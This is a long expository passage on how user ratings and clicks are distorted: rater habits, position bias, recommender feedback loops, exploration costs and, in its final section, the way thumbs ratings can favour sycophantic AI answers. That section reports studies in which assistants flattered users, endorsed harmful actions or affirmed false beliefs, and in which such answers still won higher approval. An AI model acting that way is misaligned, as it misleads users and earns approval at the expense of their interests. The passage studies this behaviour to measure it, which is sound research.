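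The effect of one artificial vote came partly from changed opinions and partly from more people voting, so the vote caused both measurement error and selection. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) describes the result as path dependence, meaning that two equally good comments can end up with different scores because one was lucky early on. Collecting more votes on each comment does not reliably remove the difference, because later voters respond to the score that early voters created.

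A site can avoid some of this by hiding the score until a user has voted, but early votes can still influence later ones if the site uses them to decide what to show. Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014, with a program that upvoted, downvoted or ignored new posts at random. Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* notes that whether people think a post is worth reading depends partly on whether it appears in their feed.

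### Personal habits

Even without pressure or influence, people use the same scale differently. A simple model of this is

rating = item quality + rater's habit + noise

A rater's habit is how far above or below the typical rater they score the same thing. If a generous rater's habit is +1 and a strict rater's is −1, the generous rater will give two more stars on average for the same quality. Noise is whatever varies from one rating to the next, such as mood or a slip of the finger.

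Employers on the freelance marketplace evidently had different habits in the scores they attached to similar words. Filippas and colleagues analysed the gap between the private score an employer gave and the score predicted from the employer's written comment. Whether the marketplace had begun to publish the scores explained only 0.2% of the variation in that gap. Allowing each employer a separate habit raised the figure to 18%, after a statistical penalty for estimating so many habits.

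The usual correction is centring, which subtracts each rater's average from that person's ratings. Suppose two people rate an office assistant's features from one to five stars, and each skips a feature they don't use.

| | Summaries | Translation | Drafting | Search | Rater's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 4 | – | 4 | 5 | 4.33 |
| Tom | – | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.67 |

Mia gave summaries four stars, which is 0.33 below her average, and Tom gave translation three stars, which is 0.33 above his. Translation therefore ranks first after centring, even though summaries have more stars.

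The ratings for drafting and search, the two features that both people rated, support the new order. Mia gave each of them two stars more than Tom did, so her four for summaries corresponds to a two from him, one star below his three for translation. Centring gave a gap of only 0.67 because each person's average includes the rating being compared.

Centring goes wrong when people have rated items of different quality. In the model, a rater's average is their habit plus the average quality of whatever they rated, apart from noise. Subtracting it leaves

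centred rating = item quality − average quality of the items this person rated

Suppose Ines and Karl have identical rating habits but use different features. Ines uses only the best two of four features and gives them five and four stars. Karl uses only the worst two and gives them three and two. After centring, each person has one feature at +0.5 and one at −0.5, so Karl's three-star feature now ranks above Ines's four-star feature, even though the original ratings had them in the right order. This is a risk in products where people keep using what works for them.

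A better method estimates every feature's quality and every rater's habit together, by finding the values that best reproduce the ratings. This works when shared items link the raters, as drafting and search link Mia and Tom, but no shared item links Ines and Karl. If Ines's habit were one star higher and her two features were each one star worse, her ratings would be the same, so no calculation can separate the two explanations. The team would need some people to rate features from both groups.

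Chat feedback has a further problem, which is that most people leave very few ratings. A user with a single rating always has a centred rating of zero, whatever they thought of the answer. A common compromise is to subtract only part of a user's deviation from the overall average. For a user with *n* ratings, that part is

*n* / (*n* + *k*)

where *k* is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of people's habits. If *k* is 5, a team subtracts a sixth of the deviation for someone with one rating and four-fifths for someone with 20. This keeps it from mistaking one bad answer for a strict user, but it can't help when generous and strict users have seen answers of different quality.

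Thumbs ratings need a slightly different model, because a user who gives a thumbs-up 95% of the time can't become ten percentage points more generous. Statisticians usually add the effects of quality and habit on the scale of log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down), which has no upper limit. A quick check is to count how many users with at least five ratings have always clicked the same thumb. These users may have strong habits or consistent experiences, but either way their ratings can't show which answers they found better.

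### What carries over to rating a machine

Personal rating habits almost certainly carry over from one setting to another, since they come from the person, not the thing being rated. Earlier ratings affect new ones only where users can see them, as in an app store or a public gallery of prompts. The typical thumbs button in a chat window shows no running total.

Retaliation is mostly not a concern when people rate a chat assistant. It could still affect ratings in another form at work, where an employee may hesitate to criticise a tool that a manager chose if ratings include the rater's name.

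People should also be less reluctant to give a product a bad rating, because the rating doesn't hurt it. Filippas and colleagues expect little inflation in product ratings for this reason, and they cite research in which Amazon's average review became more negative over time. This prediction may fail for customer support that combines software with human staff, because a customer who thinks the score will affect a particular employee may be generous even if the software caused the problem.

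People might still be polite to a machine out of habit. In a 1994 experiment, a computer tutored participants, praised its own performance and then asked them to evaluate it. Those who answered on the same computer gave it an average of 5.6, while those who answered on an identical computer in another room gave it 4.5. This suggested that people avoid criticising a computer directly, as they would a human teacher, but each group had only ten people.

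*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the experiment with 132 participants. Both groups gave an average of 5.7. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so it is strong evidence against a difference as large as the original one, but it could have missed a small one. Heyselaar also mentions that participants today may assume all computers are connected, so both groups may have been polite.

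A desktop computer that avoids the word "I" is also a poor stand-in for a chat assistant that apologises and offers encouragement. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that people will apply social rules to chatbots because chatbots are newer and give stronger social cues, but most of the available evidence on related behaviour points the other way. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to make a good impression on an interviewer they believed to be human than on a computer. In *One size fits all?* (2026), participants treated robots less considerately than they treated people.

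Studies of how people write to AI systems also suggest limited politeness. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified the tone of users in 250,000 conversations and found 81.5% blunt, 5.6% polite and 0.9% rude. Blunt here means short commands with no softening words, which doesn't imply a low opinion of the assistant. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,684 people in which politeness towards an AI system declined over a session. It also describes a study of 25 students who were more polite to ChatGPT when speaking than when typing, so teams that build voice assistants have some reason to be careful.

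None of these studies of robots and AI systems measured whether politeness raises the ratings people give a chatbot. With so little evidence, the 1994 result doesn't justify subtracting a "politeness bonus" from a team's scores.

The team can run its own version of the experiment instead. In a random half of conversations, the assistant itself asks how well it did. In the other half, users see the same question and scale at the same point, but on a plain form. If the assistant's question gets higher ratings and the response rates are similar, politeness is a likely cause. If the response rates differ, the team first has to find out whether different kinds of people answered the two versions.

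Inflation over time needs a separate check because users' standards can change even when nobody is being polite. Users of AI products may well become stricter as they get used to better answers, which would lower ratings even if quality stayed the same. To check for this, a team can keep an old version of the model running for a small random share of users and track its ratings. If the ratings change, either standards have changed or people are using the product for different things. Comparing ratings within the same kinds of request helps distinguish the two. The team can also repeat the freelance-market analysis by using a model trained on last year's comments to predict this year's ratings, then checking whether users now give different scores for the same words.

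## Checking what position and exposure do to feedback

The checks so far are for distortions that come from the people giving feedback. Products also distort feedback, because people can judge only what they are shown. *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank in eCommerce Search* (Aslanyan and Porwal, 2018) describes two such distortions that affect sites like eBay. Shoppers can't click on a listing that the search engine leaves out, and they are more likely to click on listings near the top of the page. The second distortion is position bias, the tendency to notice, click or prefer something because of where it appears.

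### The examination model

The simplest model of position bias assumes that people click on an item only if they look at it and find it relevant:

chance of a click = chance that the user examines the position × chance that the item is relevant

Suppose a search page has two slots. Users examine the top slot 90% of the time and the lower slot 30%. Item A is in the top slot, but item B is relevant to more people.

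| | Relevant to | Slot examined | Clicks per 100 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A (top slot) | 20% of users | 90% of the time | 18 |
| Item B (lower slot) | 50% of users | 30% of the time | 15 |

A company that ranks items by clicks will keep A on top. In the next round, A again gets about 18 clicks per 100 views and B gets about 15, which seems to confirm the ranking. Users examine A's slot three times as often as B's, so B can overtake A only if it is relevant to more than three times as many users as A, or more than 60% of them.

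If the company swapped the two items, B would get 45 clicks per 100 views and A would get 6. The page would then get 51 clicks instead of 33.

The company could recover the 20% and the 50% by dividing each item's clicks by the chance that users examine its slot, but it would need to know those chances first. It can't work them out from the click counts, because B's 15 clicks could also come from an item relevant to 25% of users in a slot that 60% of them examine.

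### What people look at and what they click

Eye-tracking can show which results people looked at before they clicked. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, asked students to answer ten questions with Google and got usable eye recordings from 29 of them. The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more. Results below the sixth got much less attention, probably because only the first five or six fitted on the screen. Before clicking on the top result, students had looked at the second 57% of the time and at the fifth only 9%.

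The top result may simply have been the best one. To test this, the researchers secretly changed the order of Google's results for some students in a second group. Of the 16 students who gave usable recordings, six saw the normal order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole list reversed. None of them suspected that the results had been manipulated.

With the list reversed, the average position of a clicked result moved from 2.66 to 4.03, and clicks per query fell from 0.80 to 0.64 as some students gave up. The students were paying some attention to relevance, since the average would not have changed if their clicks had depended only on position. But position also affected their choices, because clicking on the same results as before would have moved the average to about 8.3 on a page of ten.

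The swapped results are more informative because students looked at both of the top two. Judges who didn't know the original order decided which of the two looked more relevant. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007) compared those judgements with the clicks in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, a longer account of the same experiments. The table covers searches in which the student clicked exactly one of the two results and the judges preferred one of them.

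| | Better result came first | Better result came second |
|---|---|---|
| Normal order | 19 of 20 clicked on it | 2 of 7 clicked on it |
| Top two swapped | 15 of 16 clicked on it | 7 of 17 clicked on it |

In both groups, students usually picked the better result when it came first but usually passed over it when it came second. The researchers suspect that the students trusted Google to put the best result on top. Each row comes from only five or six students, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it is large enough to suggest that the examination model is incomplete, because position seems to affect whether people click on a result even after they have looked at it.

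Clicks also depend on the other results on the page. When the list was reversed, students clicked on results that the judges considered less relevant on average. A click is therefore closer to a comparison with the other results the user saw than to an absolute judgment of relevance.

For this reason, Joachims and colleagues suggest reading clicks as comparisons. If someone skips the second result and clicks on the third, they probably preferred the third. In the first experiment, these comparisons agreed with the judges 81% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 90% of the time. But the method can only produce preferences that contradict the current order, so an algorithm trained on them tends to reverse the ranking, as Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) point out in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*.

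Most chat windows show one answer at a time, so position bias mainly affects lists within the product, such as cited sources, suggested follow-up questions or code completions. When a product shows two answers side by side and asks for a vote, their order can affect the vote. Position may also matter within a long answer, because a user who stops after the first paragraph can't react to a mistake in the last one.

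### Measuring examination with random swaps

Collecting more clicks does not replace knowing how often people examine each slot. In their 2016 work, Joachims and colleagues trained a ranking algorithm on simulated clicks with a strong position bias. When the algorithm ignored the bias, training it on five times as many clicks did not improve its rankings.

A company can measure position bias by randomly deciding, before it shows a page, whether to swap the item in the top slot with the item in, say, slot 5. As *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) explains, because the swaps are random, the items that stay on top and those that move down are equally relevant on average. Any difference in their click rates beyond sampling error must then come from the slot.

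In the example, item A gets 18 clicks per 100 views in the top slot and would get 6 in the lower one, so users examine the lower slot a third as often. The swap doesn't reveal the actual examination rates, 90% and 30%, but the ratio is enough to rank the items correctly. Counting each click on B three times as much as a click on A puts B well ahead.

Joachims and colleagues used this method for seven days on a search engine for scientific articles. They swapped the top result with one from a random position among the first 21, then smoothed the noisy ratios using the overall click rates. They estimated that users were about 12% as likely to examine the least examined position as the top one.

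The rarer clicks are, the more views it takes to estimate the ratio precisely. With 1,000 views in each slot, item A would get about 180 clicks on top and 60 below, and the estimated ratio of 0.33 would typically be off by about 0.05. With 10,000 views in each slot, the typical error would fall to about 0.015.

If people also trust the top result more, the swap measures the combined effect of trust and examination. A single ratio per slot is then exact only if trust raises clicks on good and bad items by the same factor. The ratios may also differ between phones and large screens, or between people who want a quick fact and people comparing products. *Consistent Position Bias Estimation without Online Interventions for Learning-to-Rank* (2018) therefore includes a model in which examination depends on context as well as position.

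Swaps make the page worse for some users if the original order was good. Suppose the company has already put B on top, so the page gets 51 clicks per 100 views. Swapping A and B reduces that by 18 clicks. If the company does this on 1% of pages, it loses about 0.35% of all clicks. If A is still on top, the swap improves the page, but the company doesn't know that in advance.

Shuffling the whole page harms the user experience more, because on a page of ten results, the best one lands in the top slot only one time in ten. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* (2018) describes this older method, which makes the average relevance equal at every position.

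A company that has tested two ranking formulas on randomly chosen users may already have suitable data, because some items will have appeared in slot 2 under one formula and slot 5 under the other. *Consistent Position Bias Estimation without Online Interventions for Learning-to-Rank* uses logs from more than one ranking formula instead of new swaps. This avoids any further changes to what users see, but it gives no information about a pair of slots if the formulas never moved items between them.

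### How feedback loops form

A feedback loop is a cycle in which feedback determines what a product shows, and what it shows determines the next feedback. In the two-item example, the company shows A on top, users click on it more, the ranking algorithm learns from those clicks, and the company shows A on top again. An item that never appears is even worse off than B, because it gets no clicks that could show it was wrongly left out.

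Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated a larger loop with 100 users. Each step worked as follows:

1. Ten new items arrived.
2. The recommender gave each user a ranked list, mixed with new items.
3. Each user chose one item, based on how much they expected to like it and how high it ranked. The second item on the list had only 57% of the pull of the first.
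4. The recommender retrained on every choice so far.

The researchers measured how much the choices of similar users overlapped under several common types of recommender, and compared this with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true tastes. If a recommender trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back. If it retrained at every step, the overlap rose above the ideal level and kept rising, but users didn't like their choices correspondingly more. Only a recommender that ranked items at random avoided this. Users who liked their choices less generally overlapped more with others.

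This simulation held tastes fixed, so the growing similarity came entirely from what the recommender showed. An analyst with only the log of choices could easily have concluded that people's tastes were converging.

The loop also distorts tests on old data. If a company judges a new recommender by how well it predicts past choices, the test favours recommenders that resemble the one in use when people made those choices. Chaney and colleagues warn that this problem affects public research datasets as well as companies' own logs.

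Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied what happens if recommendations change people's tastes. In their simulation, a user has an interest score μ for each of 100 items, and the chance of clicking on an item that the system shows is

1 / (1 + e^(−μ))

The probability of a click is 50% at a score of 0 and 73% at a score of 1. A click raises the item's score by a small amount δ, and a view without a click lowers it by δ. With δ at 0.01, the largest value in the simulation, an item with a score of 1 gains 0.01 × (0.73 − 0.27), or about 0.005, on average each time the system shows it. An item with a score of −1 loses the same amount. Small likes and dislikes therefore tend to grow. The researchers prove that under fairly mild conditions, the score of an item that the system keeps showing will eventually move past any limit.

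The simulated system showed five items at a time. With every recommender except a random one, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items. A recommender that had perfect information about the user's current interests made those interests drift faster than two that had to learn from clicks and sometimes showed unfamiliar items. Adding a little random noise to the perfect recommender sped up the drift because it led to items whose appeal grew quickly, but adding more noise slowed the drift again. The best protection was continuous exploration combined with a steadily growing supply of new items.

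These results depend on the assumption that clicking on something makes people want more of it, but people also get bored. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe a user's interests directly, which makes the assumption hard to check. Newer simulations show that the outcome depends on what a team measures. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), which models online shopping with regular retraining, individual customers bought a wider range of items, while purchases overall became concentrated on fewer items. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reports that each person's choices became less varied with every recommender tested when users followed recommendations at a constant rate. Both findings could be right if a recommender first introduces people to new things and then, as it retrains, narrows what it offers.

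### A test on a real platform

Feedback loops on real platforms are hard to study because companies rarely share their data and most studies are short. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) uses an unusually good experiment from a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. For a week in 2022, the platform encouraged people to go to bed by showing short videos in which 28 celebrities reminded viewers that it was late. It ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The change was tiny, because a typical user gets about 400 videos a day and the boost stopped once one reminder had appeared in the user's feed.

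The researchers compared 100,000 users from each group. Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group with the boost, although the campaign was meant to reduce it. Total use was 2.18% higher. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign ended.

The mix of videos changed too. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of gaming videos in the feed was about 4% higher than in the control group, and the share of book videos was 2.4% lower. These are relative changes, so gaming went from 3.9% of the feed to about 4.1%. The researchers think the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity-related content, which left it with little data that could correct the mistake. Users' reactions to the reminders supplied that data, and the recommender adjusted.

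Random assignment makes it very likely that the campaign caused the lasting changes, but it doesn't show how much the recommender contributed. The reminders could also have worked like advertisements and made people more interested in entertainment, and the effects of advertising can also persist and spread to related products. Luo and colleagues therefore looked separately at what the recommender showed and how much of it people watched. The recommender kept showing more videos from categories related to celebrity entertainment, which suggests that it contributed to the lasting changes. But people also watched a larger share of what it showed them in almost every category, which could reflect either better matching or a greater appetite for videos. Celebrity videos gained only 0.6% after the campaign, much less than gaming videos, which fits the researchers' account somewhat poorly. The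 experiment is still good evidence that a small, temporary change in what people see can alter both their feed and their behaviour for weeks.

Loops in chat are slower, because users' reactions affect the assistant mainly when the company trains a new version. It is also harder to find out which conversations a company trained on. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) looks for a loop in 837,989 conversations from a site that gave access to ChatGPT, and treats a fall in the diversity of concepts people mention as a warning sign. OpenAI may not have trained on those conversations, so the analysis depends on the assumption that they resemble ChatGPT use in general.

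### Design responses and their costs

The easiest response is to log what the product showed, where it appeared and which version of the system chose it. Chaney and colleagues consider it the minimum to record the recommender alongside users' behaviour. On the video platform, users watch about 120 of their 400 daily videos for five seconds or more. A log of only those videos would omit the roughly 280 that users saw and skipped. If the system chooses at random among several options, the log should also include the probability of each choice, because analysts can't reliably reconstruct it later. For a chat assistant, the log should include the model version, its instructions and any alternative answers on the screen.

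Logging takes storage and engineering time, and detailed records of what each person saw create a privacy risk. Logging also provides no evidence of how users would have reacted to something the product never showed.

To check how exposure affects feedback, a team has to reserve some exposure for items the system wouldn't normally pick, which engineers call exploration. If random items satisfy 30% of users and the usual picks satisfy 60%, giving 2% of views to random items lowers overall satisfaction by 0.6 percentage points. Real systems can usually reduce this loss by exploring only among plausible items. *Online Matching* (2023) describes a Google experiment that used 6% of user traffic to explore a tenth of a pool of roughly ten million new videos. User engagement fell by 0.05%.

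The benefits take longer to appear. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, reserved slots for new and rarely watched videos on a large short-video platform. Once a video had received a set number of positive reactions, it had to compete normally. The number of videos that then got more than 100 further positive reactions within a week rose by 119%. Over three months, the number that became far more popular rose by about half.

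An ordinary A/B test would have missed this gain, because both groups of users normally draw on the same videos, and a video discovered by the exploring group soon reaches the other. Su and colleagues therefore divided the videos as well as the users, so that, for example, 5% of users explored only 5% of the videos. In a separate experiment, they hid a random part of the collection from some users. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over the four weeks of the test. This supports the idea that a larger pool of discoverable videos benefits users, though it doesn't measure the effect of exploration directly.

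A chat company can explore by answering a small random share of requests with a different model or style. The average harm may be small, but a bad medical answer can do far more harm than a dull video, so exploration should exclude high-stakes requests. The results then don't apply to those requests, which the company needs to check another way.

The third response is a holdout group, a random set of users whose version of the product does not learn from user feedback. For example, a video service could show them the newest videos first, or a chat company could give them a model trained without user ratings. Comparing these users with everyone else shows what the feedback loop has changed, including effects that build up over months.

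Holdouts can be expensive. Luo and colleagues cite experiments in which people left Facebook or switched to a chronological feed, and usage and engagement fell by roughly 20% to 50%. At a 20% loss, holding out 1% of users would reduce a company's total usage by 0.2%, which hurts the company but not necessarily the users. For a chat assistant, the main cost is training and maintaining a second model. Freezing an old model is cheaper, but the comparison then also includes every unrelated improvement made since.

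The holdout group has to stay in place long enough for the effects of earlier recommendations to fade. The effect of one boosted video on late-night use had not disappeared after eight weeks, so earlier recommendations would still influence feedback from a two-week holdout. Moving people in and out more often shares the inconvenience more fairly but makes the group less useful as a comparison. The team also has to keep the group's content separate where it can. If holdout users choose from videos that became popular because of the feedback loop, their feedback is only partly independent of it.

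## Checking whether users approve of answers that do not serve them

User ratings can favour the worse of two assistants even if every user rates every conversation, reports exactly what they think and is unaffected by where anything appears on the screen. Users may like an answer because it agrees with them, or fail to see that it is wrong. Its benefits or harms may also appear only after they have rated it.

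It helps to ask what would change the user's rating. Someone who missed an error would probably change their rating after learning about it, and someone who rated too early would change it later. But someone who likes agreement may know all the facts and still give a thumbs-up, and it is debatable whether that rating is wrong.

### The preference for agreement

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters users at the expense of accuracy or of their interests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues gave an early account of how human ratings might encourage this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite that work as evidence that models may abandon correct answers when a user challenges them, and that people choosing between two answers can favour the one that agrees with the user, even when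 it is no more truthful.

Later work has narrowed the claim. An assistant should agree with a user who is right, so a preference for agreement may partly be a preference for correct answers. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two preferences in three datasets of people's choices between answers. A language model rated how much each answer validated the user, on a seven-point scale, and judged whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how often people chose the more validating answer minus how often they chose the less validating one, in percentage points.

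| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The HH-RLHF choices come from crowdworkers who picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena collects votes from real users of a public website, and Community Alignment from annotators in five countries. The overall preference for validation is modest, and in all three datasets the most common result was two equally validating answers. But in Chatbot Arena, the dataset closest to user feedback, people strongly favoured validation when they made moral claims that the grader judged invalid. This doesn't prove that validation caused their choices, because the two answers usually came from different models and may have differed in other ways.

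Experiments can better isolate the cause by changing how one model responds to the user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how often 11 models took the user's side in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, later published in *Science*. They tested the models on general requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and thousands of statements about harmful or dishonest actions. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), the models endorsed the user 49% more often than people did on the advice requests and Reddit posts, and endorsed the harmful actions 47% of the time.

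The 49% is probably a difference in percentage points, though it is easy to misread as a relative increase. In the 2025 preprint, the models sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit cases. The human figure for those cases is zero because the researchers had picked only posts that readers had condemned, and a percentage increase from zero can't be calculated. The comparison on general advice also leaves out answers that took no explicit position on the user's actions. For a typical model, that left only 885 of about 3,000 requests.

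Cheng and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that had been told to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. People who talked to the agreeing version rated its answers 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They also trusted it more. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. In a second experiment, 804 people each read a lightly edited Reddit post about a conflict, imagined that they had written it, and then read a single AI answer. They again rated the agreeing answer 9% higher in quality, and it changed their view of who was right twice as much as in the first experiment.

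This design has no neutral model. The disagreeing model treated people's behaviour as morally unacceptable, so its lower ratings may reflect a dislike of condemnation more than a liking for agreement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral assistant that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, those who talked to the agreeing assistant consistently found the conversations more helpful than those who talked to the neutral one did.

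In a separate test, 500 people tried an agreeing, a neutral and a challenging assistant without knowing which was which. When they chose one to continue with, 54.6% picked the agreeing assistant, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

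The neutral comparison also weakens part of the case that agreement does harm. Ibrahim and colleagues had another 1,099 people discuss a conflict with either the agreeing or the neutral assistant. After one conversation, people who used the agreeing assistant did not blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than people who used the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so the results don't contradict each other, but some of the effects they found may come from the model that condemned people.

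Making a model more agreeable does not always raise its ratings. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model. One version put accuracy ahead of agreement, one had no special instructions, and two were told to be agreeable, to different degrees. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pressing each version to accept a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version gave the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the default and 9% for the most agreeable version. Yet the 200 participants rated their satisfaction with the accuracy-first version at 3.76 out of 5 on average, and with the default at 4.41. The two agreeable versions did not score significantly higher than the default, perhaps because the default was already fairly agreeable.

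Naveed and Fain warn that their instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as how often it agreed. People rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful, so it may have lost approval because its wording was blunt. A team that sees a similar drop should test a version that disagrees just as often but more warmly before concluding that users dislike accuracy.

### Errors that users cannot see

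Even a user who wants the truth can reward a wrong answer. Let *w* be the share of answers that contain an error and *d* the share of those errors that users notice. If everyone rates, and people give a thumbs-down only for errors they notice, the share of thumbs-up is

1 − *w*·*d*

The worse of two models can then win if its errors are harder to notice.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with an error | 10% | 20% |
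| Errors that users notice | 80% | 30% |
| Share of thumbs-up | 92% | 94% |

Model D makes twice as many errors but scores two points higher. If a new version gets more thumbs-up, the ratings alone can't show whether it makes fewer errors or just less obvious ones.

Biased advice can be hard to notice. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people described the agreeing and disagreeing models as objective about equally often. One reason may be that models rarely say outright that the user is right. In an example from Stanford, a user had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model called the behaviour "unconventional" but attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

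People recognize flattery better when asked about it directly. In an experiment reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones. Those chatbots may have been more blatant than an ordinary assistant. Still, the result suggests that a general question about quality can miss flattery that users would report if asked about it.

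Anthropic has looked for this problem in real ratings. Sharma and colleagues, whose work on distorted beliefs, values and actions was discussed earlier, classified more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude. They flagged a conversation for "disempowerment potential" if it could lead the user to believe something false, or if the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. In some of the flagged conversations, Claude agreed that a user was under surveillance, called a partner toxic or wrote messages for the user to send word for word.

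All three kinds of flagged conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up than rated conversations did on average. The pattern was similar across subjects, so it does not arise only because people rate more generously on certain subjects, such as relationships.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. The share of thumbs-up was still above average in conversations where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average where they seemed to have acted or made judgements against their own values. This fits the idea that people mark down the harms they recognise. But the researchers often identified the second kind of harm from users' expressions of regret, so low approval is to be expected in those conversations.

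The comparison has other limits. It covers only people who chose to rate, and the researchers warn that such data may contain more problematic conversations than ordinary use. Each rating applied to a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Many of the flagged conversations in the study's examples ran to dozens or hundreds of messages, and long conversations may get high ratings partly because people who dislike an assistant tend to leave sooner.

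Severe cases are also rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, the most common of the three severe kinds, severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. Cases this rare would barely change a product's overall share of thumbs-up, so a team won't find them by watching that number.

The researchers then tested whether a reward model, which predicts human approval, had the same preference. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. For each prompt, they selected the answer that the reward model scored highest from increasingly large sets of these answers. As the sets grew, the share of disempowering answers among those selected would rise if the reward model favoured them and fall if it penalised them.

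The share of disempowering answers hardly changed. Anthropic had trained this reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It did not lean towards disempowering answers as the raw thumbs ratings did, but it did little to prevent them either. The prompts were artificial, and the model that graded the answers sometimes classified very similar ones differently, so the test could have missed a weak preference.

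### Benefits and harms that come later

Ratings can also undervalue something that helps. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Microsoft Research in which 297 workers each wrote two briefs with an AI assistant. For the first brief, about half of the workers, chosen at random, also used a writing aid. It asked them to specify their message, their reader and what they wanted the reader to do, and then helped them break the task into parts. The others used the same assistant without the aid. Nobody had the aid for the second brief.

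People with the aid wrote better first briefs, by 0.09 points on a scale from 1 to 4, or about 0.3 standard deviations. They also wrote slightly better second briefs, by 0.07 points, after the aid was gone. Three days later, 65% of them could recall the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others. But they rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale, felt less in control and reported a higher mental workload.

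A language model graded the essays after the researchers removed the formatting. Human raters who judged 107 of the essays found a larger improvement, but they saw the headings and layout, which may have influenced them. The difference in recall is less certain because only 159 people returned for the memory test.

A company that chose between the two versions by helpfulness ratings would have dropped the aid. That might not have been a mistake, because the aid raised the average time spent on the first brief from 16 to 28 minutes and improved the brief only a little. Someone with a deadline could reasonably call that less helpful. But these workers did not know how their brief would have turned out without the aid, and they rated the AI before they could know that their next brief would also be better. A rating given straight after the first brief therefore leaves out part of the benefit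 of using the aid regularly.

Education has similar cases. Kewenig and colleagues cite research in which students learned more from active classes but felt that they had learned less. They also cite field studies in which AI helped students with homework but made them do worse in closed-book exams. A student who rated the assistant after finishing the homework could sincerely approve of it without knowing how it would affect their exam performance.

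Harm can also be delayed. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, each person had 12 conversations about personal matters. Those who used the agreeing assistant rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people and did not differ in mood.

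The effect on satisfaction is small, and the researchers had planned that measure as exploratory. They had also chosen topics in which the user was considering something that might be unwise, so that uncritical support could do harm. The effect may therefore be smaller in ordinary use, although people use assistants for much longer than three weeks. The helpfulness ratings after each conversation did not reveal the effect.

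### When the users may be right

Users are sometimes right to rate an agreeable answer highly. Someone who has just lost a job may need encouragement more than a list of their errors. In a study of 391 people by Ibrahim and colleagues, those who talked to the agreeing assistant felt better supported emotionally than those who talked to the neutral one. Both groups rated the practical advice and new perspectives they got about the same, so the first group saw no drawback to the extra support.

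The researchers' standard for a good answer is also open to dispute. The Reddit verdicts come from strangers who had heard only one side of the story. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their human answers probably reflect American norms, and they do not claim to define how a model should behave. When people discussed their own conflicts, nobody established who was at fault, and being less willing to apologise is bad only if an apology is due. A person who habitually takes the blame might be better off with the agreeing assistant.

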